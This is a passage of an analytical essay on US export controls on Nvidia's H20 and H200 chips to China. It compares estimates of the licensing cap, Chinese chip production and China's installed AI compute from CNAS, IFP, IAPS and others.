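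Huang has kept to this position. In May 2026 he said the controls had "largely backfired" and that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero" (Malik, *NVDA Stock Gains In Premarket*, 2026). In remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December 2026, he again warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). He has a large commercial interest in the question. In 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

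On this view, a ban leaves China with less compute for a few years but a stronger chip industry afterwards, and sales do the reverse. Which is better depends partly on when AI will matter most. Patel suggested that the next few years were the critical ones. Huang replied that, if so, it was even more urgent for the world's models to run on American technology during those years.

His evidence that China can catch up quickly is weaker than it sounds. He told the CSIS audience that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20–30%, so that it "doesn't take long to catch up". Even at those rates, a company with 5% of Nvidia's output, which was McGuire's generous figure for Huawei in 2025, would need about six to seven years to match Nvidia. The 20–30% figure also covers the whole semiconductor industry outside China, including memory and phone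 chips, and American AI compute has been growing much faster. If it triples each year, as Egan and Sanders assumed, a Chinese industry that doubles each year will fall further behind.

It is also hard to show that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who advised the commerce secretary on export controls under Biden, points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that this drive is much older than the restrictions on AI chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Albergotti that Huawei's chips were "lousy" because of export controls, since the first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from TSMC's 7-nanometre production. Allen and Huang are partly talking about different controls, because withholding Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei is limited in what it can make for them when it lacks access to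 foundries and chipmaking machines.

Some of Huang's claims conflict. He said in May 2026 that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If so, H200s would add little, but Chinese companies would also have little reason to come to depend on them.

### A few hundred thousand chips or several million

Phillips-Robins thinks the defenders of the sales are too confident and the critics too alarmed. He argues that how many chips China can buy matters much more than which ones. Labs need large numbers of chips for research as well as for training and running their models, and in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research. A few hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that got them but leave the United States with a large advantage, while several million could upend the competition.

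For the larger case, he cites the Institute for Progress, which expected China to buy more than two million chips in a year if sales were unrestricted. He writes that this would cut the American advantage in installed compute from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. The lower end is hard to believe for installed compute, because even if America's stopped growing, China's would have to increase more than eightfold to bring the ratio from 10 to 1.2. The range makes more sense as a comparison of the compute each country acquires in one year.

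Small sales might also increase Chinese developers' supply by less than the number of chips sold. These developers already smuggle in Nvidia chips and rent others in data centres abroad, in Malaysia for example. Phillips-Robins expects that if licensed sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the H200s would replace smuggled or rented chips. The critics' reasoning about Huawei applies here too, though: a company that can't get enough chips may buy licensed H200s and keep its other sources.

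He thought a slow trickle was likely because the licence requirement gives officials so much control. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips and an expiry date for each licence, and it can revoke a licence at any time. The State, Energy and Defense departments also have a say. Officials could hold back each batch until China delivered something in return, such as rare earths. Lutnick had already linked the return of the H20 to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

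Phillips-Robins cites chip sales to the Middle East as a precedent. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of Nvidia processors, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved only 35,000. Part of the delay was reportedly because Lutnick wanted the Emirates to make their promised investments in the United States first. The episode shows that officials can be slow, but it is poor evidence that they would limit sales to protect a lead in compute, since a government that trades chips for concessions may well sell more when the concessions are good.

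Critics of the sales largely accept that the number of chips sold matters. When Trump announced the decision, McGuire wrote that the quantity approved "will be key", and thezvi wanted strict limits if it was too late to stop the sales. They disagree with Phillips-Robins about whether Washington would keep the number low. CNAS estimates that the cap set in January was just under 900,000 H200-equivalents, which is between Phillips-Robins's two cases.

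Phillips-Robins is more sceptical about the plan to weaken Huawei, because he too expected Beijing to protect Huawei's sales. He argues that taking Huawei's customers would work best if the United States also stopped China from buying the machines it needs to make more chips, particularly immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government may not want to give up the business while the United States is selling China finished chips.

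### Limits tied to relative compute

Four months later, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan proposed limits on the sales. They note that before 2022, American policy generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, and that the Biden administration then switched to keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Phillips-Robins and Tan want to return to a relative advantage but measure it in total compute.

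Their proposal has two parts. The first would let American companies sell chips only as good as the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, not counting prototypes. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese buyers would not automatically benefit each time American chip design advanced. Nvidia could not yet sell the H200 under this limit, since Huawei doesn't expect to match it until late 2027.

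Someone would have to decide what counts as a match, because the H20 would pass a test of arithmetic speed but fail one of memory bandwidth.

The second part limits quantity. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American compute advantage at somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest a target of about 8 or 9 to 1. The arithmetic is simple:

permitted exports = (American compute ÷ target ratio) − Chinese compute from all other sources

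The table applies this formula to three possible values of today's ratio. It gives the permitted exports as a percentage of American compute, assuming that neither country's other compute changes.

| Ratio today | Target 8 to 1 | Target 9 to 1 | Target 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 1 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0 |
| 12 to 1 | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

With a US-to-China compute ratio of 10 to 1 today and a target of 8 to 1, China could import 25,000 H200-equivalents for every million in the United States. This allowance would grow with American compute and shrink with every chip China made or smuggled.

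The last column is roughly Moolenaar's position. He would allow sales only while the American advantage is at least 10 to 1. In an August 2025 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he similarly proposed limiting sales to chips at most marginally better than China's own and holding China's total compute to 10% of America's.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the premise. He wrote in July 2026, as quoted by EconoTimes, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." On that view, aiming for an 8 to 1 lead means deliberately giving up part of a 10 to 1 lead.

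A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the present ratio precisely. As the table shows, a target of 8 to 1 would permit three times as many exports if the true ratio is 12 as it would if the ratio is 9. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated it at about 800,000. Estimates of smuggling are just as uncertain. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to calculate the ratio once a year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are set up for such commercial analysis, and a wrong figure would apply to a whole year of orders.

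They conclude that officials must choose between a strict ratio, if they are more afraid of strengthening China, and a looser one, if they are more afraid of costing American companies harmless sales. Selling too many chips is harder to undo in one respect, because China keeps them for years, while officials can approve a delayed sale later. But if Huang is right about software, customers who move to Huawei in the meantime will be hard to win back.

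## What the H20 could add

Any ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on how much weight each chip is given, and the H20 is unusually hard to weight because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's but gave it more memory bandwidth. Analysts who judged it by arithmetic speed considered it outdated, while those who judged it by bandwidth considered it better for inference than any chip Chinese companies could buy at home.

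### Weak at training, strong at decode

Engineers describe the balance between a chip's processor and its memory by the ridge point, which is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte:

ridge point = arithmetic speed ÷ memory bandwidth

A chip's ridge point is its processing speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A task that needs more operations per byte than this is limited by the processor, and one that needs fewer is limited by memory bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the ridge point at about 74 operations per byte for the H20 (296 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.0 TB/s) and about 590 for the H100 (1,979 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s).

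Decode falls far below both figures. Liu calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, answering 64 requests at once, needs only about 11 operations for each byte it reads. Running at 80% of their memory bandwidth, an H20 would use 12% of its arithmetic speed and an H100 about 1.5%. Most of the arithmetic speed that Nvidia removed from the H20 would therefore have gone unused in this kind of work.

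In decode, then, the H20 should be about 19% faster than the H100, because its bandwidth is 19% higher. This is close to the claim that first made the chip controversial. SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) said, before mass production began, that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. Critics of the sales often repeated the figure as if it covered all inference, but it can't apply to prefill, where the H100's much higher arithmetic speed matters.

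The H20 is poor value for training. A Chinese lab would need 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of one H200. At $11,500 each, they would cost about $77,000, compared with $25,000–30,000 for the H200. At 16-bit precision, the H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s, less than half the 312 TFLOP/s that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives for the A100, released in 2020. The H20 compares better on memory bandwidth, where $13,800 worth of H20s would match one H200.

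Engineers who run models on H20s describe the same trade-off. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for serving DeepSeek-R1 that was meant to match the response times of high-end GPUs while keeping the H20's cost advantage. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compared the H20 with Nvidia's B300 on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. In the number formats used, the B300 had about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed and 1.67 times its bandwidth, but its best output speed was only 1.42 times as high, at 383.7 tokens (pieces of words) per second against 271.

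That test favored the H20 in two ways. The system answered one request at a time, which uses little of the processor's computing power, and the H20s were a later version with 141 GB of memory instead of 96 GB. The bandwidth ratio implies that this version reads memory at about 4.8 TB/s, as fast as an H200. Prefill was slower. Four servers with a total of 32 H20s took 43.7 seconds to process a million-token prompt.

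### What $16 billion of orders amounted to

The Institute for Progress made the fullest case against the chip in *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025 just before Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. The institute estimated that China already had around a million, so the orders would more than double the country's stock.

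In FP8 computing speed, 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H200s (1.3 million × 296 ÷ 1,979). In memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.08 million (1.3 million × 4.0 ÷ 4.8). CNAS thought the January 2026 cap would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, so the H20s would amount to less than a quarter of the cap by FP8 speed but would exceed it by memory bandwidth.

The institute wrote that the H20 orders were over six times the size of xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 GPUs. That figure compares chip counts, and the institute acknowledged in a footnote that Colossus used H100s. The orders equal about one Colossus in arithmetic throughput and nearly eight in memory bandwidth.

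Every request to a real service involves both prefill and decode, so the true figure lies between these two conversions. Suppose an H200 would spend half its time on each. An H20 would take 6.7 times as long on the prefill and 1.2 times as long on the decode, or about four times as long in all, so 1.3 million H20s would do the work of about 330,000 H200s. If prefill took up only a tenth of the H200's time, the same H20s would do the work of about 740,000. The figure is lower for services that process long documents and higher for those that generate long answers. A company with other chips to spare can use them for prefill and keep its H20s for decode, which brings the figure closer to the 1.08 million for decode alone.

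Doubling the stock of H20s would also fall far short of doubling Chinese compute. RAND estimated in spring 2025 that the chip dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a front company were equivalent to about a million H100s. The compute that the H20 orders would have added works out to about a fifth of that.

The institute gave bandwidth more weight because developers had begun to use inference to build models as well as to run them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the ones that succeed. Developers also have models write synthetic training data, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 get better results by producing more text before they answer. All of this takes a lot of decoding, so H20s could help a lab make a better model even if it did the rest of the training on other chips. Twenty national security experts called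 the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in a letter, quoted by 3DTested, that asked the Commerce Department to restore the ban.

The institute also made a legal argument, based on US rules that forbade exporting H20s for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". The rules defined this as a system capable of 200 petaFLOP/s (200,000 TFLOP/s) at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, so the three buyers would have had to spread their chips over nearly 500 separate clusters to stay below that limit.

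The institute thought Tencent had probably exceeded the threshold already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek trained a model of about the same size in under two months on 2,048 H800s, an earlier Nvidia chip for China with the H100's arithmetic speed. The inference is plausible but uncertain, since the Tencent instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a late and much smaller stage of training. The threshold is also low. In arithmetic speed, 2,700 H20s equal only about 400 H200s, so a breach would matter more for Nvidia's legal position than for the balance of compute.

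### How far "fourth best" answers the critics

Lutnick's description of the H20 as "fourth best" is about right for memory bandwidth, where the H20 comes behind the Blackwells and the H200 but ahead of the H100. It is too generous for arithmetic speed, where the H20 is slower than all of them and, at 16 bits, slower than the A100. The ranking is a fair response to worries about large training runs, but it is little guide to inference, because the H20 still has more than 80% of the H200's bandwidth.

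A Chinese buyer would also compare the H20 with Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress cited reports that the Ascend 910C had about 60% of the H100's performance at inference. Combined with the SemiAnalysis figure, this would make the H20 about twice as fast as the 910C. The H20's bandwidth is only 25% higher, so either Huawei's software accounts for much of the difference or the two estimates come from different kinds of test.

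Other defenders focused more on who would replace the H20 than on how it ranked. Stacy Rasgon, who covers chipmakers at Bernstein Research, told Fortune that banning the H20 meant "effectively handing the AI market and training over" to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies. Cambricon's revenue had risen about 44-fold to $402.7 million in the first half of 2025. Rasgon described this as going from "tiny to small". It was still small compared with Nvidia's H20 sales, which had been more than ten times as much in a single quarter.

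### How many H20s Nvidia sold

Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales of the H20, so analysts estimate them from revenue and prices. In July 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver over a million H20s and earn about $12 billion from AI chips in China that year (Qian, 2024, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion*). Analysts cited by Reuters in February 2025 estimated the number of H20s at about a million.

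Revenue figures collected by the research group Epoch AI allow a rough check. Epoch's *Methodology* attributes about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue between February 2024 and April 2025 to the H20. Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion, so the H20's share would be about $13.3 billion. At Epoch's average price of $12,200, that is 1.1 million chips, and its price range of $10,000–15,000 gives 0.9 to 1.3 million. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch takes its prices partly from the same press reports.

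Nvidia's reported sales give a firmer starting point for 2025. It reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April, or roughly 400,000 chips at Epoch's 2025 price of about $11,400. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth, or about 220,000 chips, in the same quarter. Some of the 400,000 may have been part of the $16 billion of orders, in which case the institute's figure of 1.3 million overstates how many chips were still to come.

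China had therefore received about 1.4 million H20s by the time of the ban. Together, they match about 210,000 H200s in arithmetic speed and nearly 1.2 million in memory bandwidth.

### What followed the approval

When Washington lifted the ban, Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, according to a Reuters report relayed by Windows Central. Together these would have covered about three-quarters of the 1.3 million. However, The Information had reported that Nvidia was telling customers its supplies were limited, which raised some doubt about the stock. Huang said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to OODA Loop.

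The US government granted licences to sell H20s to China in August 2025, but few sales followed. Fortune reported late that month that Nvidia was leaving these sales out of its next forecast. Nvidia had sold $650 million worth of H20s in the quarter to July, but to a customer outside China, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia called H20 sales "insignificant" in the quarter to October, according to a commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

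Nvidia earned a total of about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to 25 January 2026. At $11,400 each, that is about 5,300 chips.

According to Nvidia's report, the Chinese government also encouraged companies to buy from domestic chipmakers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre chips, including those designed for China. After American legislators proposed compulsory features for AI chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulators reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, which American export rules required it to do.

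A Chinese agency also endorsed new standards for chips in new and renovated data centres. The standards are based partly on a chip's computing performance relative to its memory bandwidth, which is in effect its ridge point. The H20's ridge point is an eighth of the H100's. Nvidia feared that Beijing could use such a standard to shut out its chips.

The Institute for Progress went further than Nvidia, writing in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20. The result was much the same whether Beijing issued a formal ban or relied on pressure.

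American policy may also have held down sales. The licences covered only certain products and customers, and the 15% fee was still unsettled. But Nvidia had licences, chips in stock and customers who had ordered $16 billion worth a few months earlier. Beijing's opposition is the most likely reason that so few of them bought. There is no sign that sales recovered later. Nvidia (2026) reported that shipments of all Hopper chips to China, including H200s, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

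The table compares the sales with the orders and the supply. The H200-equivalents are based on the specifications of the original 96 GB H20, so the figures in the bandwidth column are too low for any H20s with 141 GB.

| | H20s | H200-equivalents by FP8 arithmetic | H200-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders reported in April 2025 | 1.3 million | 194,000 | 1.08 million |
| Sales in 2024 | about 1 million | 150,000 | 830,000 |
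| Sales from late January to April 2025 | about 400,000 | 60,000 | 330,000 |
| Stock and new TSMC order, July 2025 | 0.9–1 million | 135,000–150,000 | 750,000–830,000 |
| Sales under the August 2025 licences | about 5,300 | 800 | 4,400 |

The approval led to about 0.4% of the sales that the institute had warned about. Those sales added negligible compute, whether measured by arithmetic or by bandwidth. The institute's view of what 1.3 million H20s would do for Chinese AI is untested, because far fewer chips arrived.

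Almost all the H20s that helped Chinese AI were sold before the ban. They were still in wide use in August 2026, when LMSYS described how to run one of DeepSeek's largest models on them.

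## How many H200s the rule allowed and how much compute they carry

Analysts based estimates of what the H20 could add on orders from Chinese companies, but for the H200 they could start from the 50% cap in the January 2026 rule. Outside estimates put that cap at about 820,000 to one million chips. Analysts differ more on how this compares with what Chinese factories would make in 2026. CNAS put it at over twice as much, and the Institute for Progress at about four times.

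### How CNAS reached 890,000

CNAS worked from Epoch AI's data on chip sales:

1. Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025.
2. About two million of these were H200s. Nvidia doesn't publish the split, so Egan and Sanders inferred it from the H200's later start, in the second quarter of 2024.
3. About 85% of the H200s went to users in the United States. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4% of the world's AI compute and other countries except China had 11.5%, which gives an American share outside China of roughly 85%.
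4. That makes 1.7 million H200s in American use, and half of that is 850,000.
5. AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal 97,000 H200s in 8-bit speed. Taking 85% and then half adds about 41,000, for a total of roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents.

The total rises to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if officials license every chip that meets the rule's technical limits. Most of the increase comes from the older H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. By the same steps, with 2.3 million H100s sold worldwide, the rule would allow about 980,000 to go to China. The remaining 430,000 or so would be other AMD chips. CNAS did not expect officials to license these untaxed chips.

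The second step is the least certain. The cap would be about 730,000 H200s if they made up 40% of the 4.3 million chips, and about 1.1 million if they made up 60%.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made its own estimate in March in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It starts from the same 4.3 million chips and assumes that half were H200s, but it puts the American share at 75%. This gives about 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs, or 817,000 chips in total. IFP allowed for as many as a million chips in case Epoch had missed some sales or the American share was higher. CNAS's 85% is the better figure here because IFP's 75% is America's share of all the world's compute, including China's, and Nvidia could not legally sell H200s in China.

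In his January article for CFR, McGuire also arrives at about one million H200s, because he treats all two million as sales to the United States. He adds that the rule could allow another million H100s.

IAPS expected further American sales to raise the cap by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, while CNAS expected the cap to stay roughly where it was. IAPS's estimate looks far too high. It would require American customers to buy about 300,000 more H200s every quarter, but combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American use, they would have raised the cap by less than 12,000. IAPS based its rate on Nvidia's production in 2024, before buyers moved to Blackwell.

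The rule's supply certification could have lowered the limit. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling H200s already in stock would leave American customers with fewer chips, but strong evidence that making new ones would. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. If officials had applied the certification requirement as IFP reads it, that stock would have been the effective limit. McGuire thought a faithful reading would block most or all exports.

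Demand was not the constraint on paper, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January.

### What Chinese factories would make in 2026

CNAS compared the cap with an estimate that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. It averaged two forecasts, one from SemiAnalysis and one from Bloomberg, after converting both into H200-equivalents by TPP. The calculation can be repeated with the Institute for Progress's finding that an H200 has about 32% more processing power than an Ascend 910C:

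- SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 910Cs. Dividing by 1.32 gives 227,000 H200-equivalents.
- Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D. The 910Cs come to 455,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS assumed that a 910D would match an H100, so the total is 555,000.
- The average is 391,000.

The average of the two forecasts is only a rough estimate because they differ by a factor of 2.4. The cap would be 3.9 times Chinese output under SemiAnalysis's forecast and 1.6 times under Bloomberg's.

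The estimates also cover different chipmakers. CNAS applied SemiAnalysis's figure to all Chinese chipmakers, because SemiAnalysis assumed that high-bandwidth memory would limit production and that Huawei would use all the memory China could get. Bloomberg's forecast covers only Huawei. McGuire's December article for the Council on Foreign Relations mentions that Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, each with 80% of the performance of an Nvidia A100. Each chip would equal about a quarter of an H200, for a total of 76,000 H200-equivalents. Adding these to Bloomberg's forecast would raise the average to about 430,000.

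Converting by TPP assumes that Huawei's specifications are accurate. If every 910C instead counts as 0.6 of an H200, based on its reported performance against the H100, the average falls to 320,000.

These adjustments are small compared with the effect of China obtaining more memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. CNAS acknowledged that production could be significantly higher if the memory shortage eased.

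### Why the headline figures differ

The published claims look further apart than they are, partly because some are multiples and others are percentage increases. An increase of 250% means the imported chips equal 2.5 times domestic output, which brings the total to 3.5 times that output. CNAS's "over twice" is an increase of about 228%.

The table shows how much Chinese production each claim implies. The last column is each estimate of the cap divided by the same figure for Chinese output, 390,000.

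| Source | Claim about the cap | Chips allowed | Implied Chinese output in 2026 (H200-equivalents) | Chips allowed ÷ 390,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Over twice domestic output | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| IAPS | Increase of over 250% | 890,000 | less than 356,000 | 2.3 |
| CFR | Increase of 250% | 1 million | 400,000 | 2.6 |
| IFP | About four times domestic output | 817,000–1 million | 204,000–250,000 | 2.1–2.6 |

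With a common baseline, the H200s would equal 2.1 to 2.6 times what China would make in the year in all four estimates. Without one, IFP's figure is 1.75 times CNAS's. If IFP assumed the upper figure of one million chips, its larger cap accounts for a factor of 1.12 and its lower estimate of Chinese output for a factor of 1.56.

IFP doesn't state its baseline, but it was probably close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. An earlier IFP estimate, which IAPS converted into Hopper chips, put China's capacity at 227,400 to 606,400 a year. The low end almost exactly equals 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. At the high end, the cap would equal only about a year and a half of Chinese production. In its January memo, IAPS used a figure near the middle and described 900,000 chips as "about 2 years" of output.

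IFP's statement that the exports would give Chinese labs "access to about four times more AI chips" than China could make is also ambiguous. If that multiple includes the domestic chips, the imports are three times domestic output, and the implied baseline rises to between 272,000 and 333,000.

McGuire's baseline of 400,000 is low compared with his own earlier estimates. In December, his median case was that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs. Those 910Cs would equal about 380,000 H200s, before counting Huawei's other half million chips or any other Chinese company's. In his deliberately generous high case, the 910Cs alone would equal 760,000 H200s, and a million H200s would then add at most about 130%.

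The forecast of Huawei's production used as the baseline therefore matters more than the size of the cap, and it mostly determines whether the H200s are estimated to double or quadruple Chinese output.

### What one company could do with 280,000 chips

IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre in Memphis, had in March 2026. If DeepSeek got every chip allowed under the cap, its compute would approach that of the largest single data centres that American companies planned for 2026.

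The comparison assumes that nearly a third of the cap goes to one company. At most three companies could each get that many.

DeepSeek is also unlikely to buy so many. It would have to add 14 times the roughly 20,000 Hopper-equivalents that Liang mentioned in the leaked transcript. At the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia was reportedly asking Chinese customers, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the purchase would cost about $7.6 billion. DeepSeek would also need a building with enough electricity. IFP lists the maximum power of an eight-chip H200 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so 280,000 chips would draw up to 357 megawatts before cooling and networking. ByteDance or Alibaba could buy and power that many chips more easily.

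DeepSeek might not need that many chips, however. About 126,000 H200s would match the 8-bit computing power of the 50,000 GB300s that Liang thought were needed for a training run as large as the biggest American ones. That is 14% of the cap, not counting the chips needed for research and for serving users.

IAPS also calculated that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million monthly users, about as many as OpenAI reported having, with 100,000 H200s. The calculation is based on the number of tokens each chip can produce, so the number of users depends on how much each person uses the service. Someone who asks a few short questions a month needs far less compute than someone who runs an AI agent all day.

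An American AI company may own several data centres and rent more. CNAS compared the cap with all the compute OpenAI had in October 2025 and found them nearly equal. But IFP estimated that OpenAI had about two million H200-equivalents at the end of that year, which would make the cap less than half of OpenAI's total. OpenAI added chips between the two dates, and IFP measured them by TPP, which favours Blackwell.

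### A forecast of what China would acquire

The figures above don't estimate how likely China was to reach the cap. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies the AI chip trade, tried to estimate this in early 2026 by simulating how much compute China would acquire during the year through four pathways: legal imports of H200s, Ascends made in China, smuggled American chips, and Ascends that foreign factories made for Huawei through front companies.

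His central forecast was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of this, domestic Ascends about 25%, and the two illegal pathways the rest. He gave a 70% chance that H200 imports would reach the cap and a 10% chance that almost none would arrive.

To compare this with the other estimates, the table converts each B300 into 2.3 H200s at 8 bits or 3.4 by TPP.

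| | B300-equivalents | H200-equivalents at 8 bits | H200-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pathways | 320,000 | 728,000 | 1.09 million |
| Legal H200 imports (60%) | 192,000 | 437,000 | 655,000 |
| Domestic Ascends (25%) | 80,000 | 182,000 | 273,000 |
| Smuggling and foreign-made Ascends (15%) | 48,000 | 109,000 | 164,000 |

The TPP column fits his probabilities better. A 70% chance of 890,000 chips gives an average of 623,000, and counting the cases in which China imports some H200s but fewer than the cap would raise it. The 8-bit conversion gives only 437,000.

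With either conversion, Grunewald expected imports to be 2.4 times domestic production, close to CNAS's ratio of 2.3, but the underlying figures differ. Measured by TPP, his figure for domestic production is about 30% below CNAS's, and his figure for imports is below the cap because he allowed for the chance that the sales would fail.

Without the H200s, his central forecast would drop from 320,000 to 128,000 B300-equivalents, slightly below the bottom of his 90% interval. His forecast therefore depended mostly on whether the two governments would let the chips through. By August, the outcome he had thought less likely, that they would not, looked closer. TrendForce called successful H200 shipments "highly uncertain" in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) and expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year.

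Grunewald left out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the companies don't own them. He noted that Oracle was building a cluster for ByteDance in Southeast Asia that might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is about 570,000 H200s by 8-bit performance or 850,000 by TPP, so this one rented site could provide nearly as much compute as all the H200s allowed under the export cap.

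### The same chips compared with China's installed stock

All the multiples so far compare the H200s with one year of Chinese production. China had also been accumulating chips for years, and the H200s look like a much smaller addition next to its existing stock.

The most detailed public count of that stock is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. He added up the chips China had obtained through each channel and converted them into H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. An H100 and an H200 are equally fast on this measure, so his figures can be compared directly with the cap.

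| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The count leaves out pending orders for H200s and MI325Xs and covers smuggling only through the end of 2025, so it is a good estimate of what China had before it received any licensed H200s. But it includes chips that have since worn out, and for some smaller Chinese chipmakers it stops in mid-2025.

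The estimates for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips are the most reliable, since Zakaria could use company filings and Epoch AI's sales data. For smuggled and rented chips, he relied on Monte Carlo simulations, which draw each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and record the spread of the results. The inputs are partly guesses, and he raised his median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of news of a single case, in which prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of plotting to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

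The next table shows how the effect of 890,000 H200s depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | H200-equivalents | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production in 2026 (CNAS) | 390,000 | 228% |
| Chips located in China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 49% |
| Chips located in China or rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 31% |
| The same, at the top of ChinaTalk's range | 4.8 million | 19% |

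The most useful comparison is probably between China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 with and without the sales. Without them, the chips already in China plus a year of domestic production would come to about 2.2 million H200-equivalents. If sales reached the full cap, the total would be 3.1 million, or 40% more.

IAPS does not clearly distinguish China's total compute from the compute it adds in a year. It writes that China's "total processing power" would increase by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. If that baseline were all the compute China had, it would have to be under 356,000 H200-equivalents, far below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The figure makes sense only as an increase in the compute China adds in one year.

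Other evidence, none of it strong, suggests that ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock is roughly right. Epoch AI estimated that China had smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using this figure instead of Zakaria's would raise the stock inside China to two million. King wrote in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's compute, compared with 56% in Zakaria's count.

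A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit.

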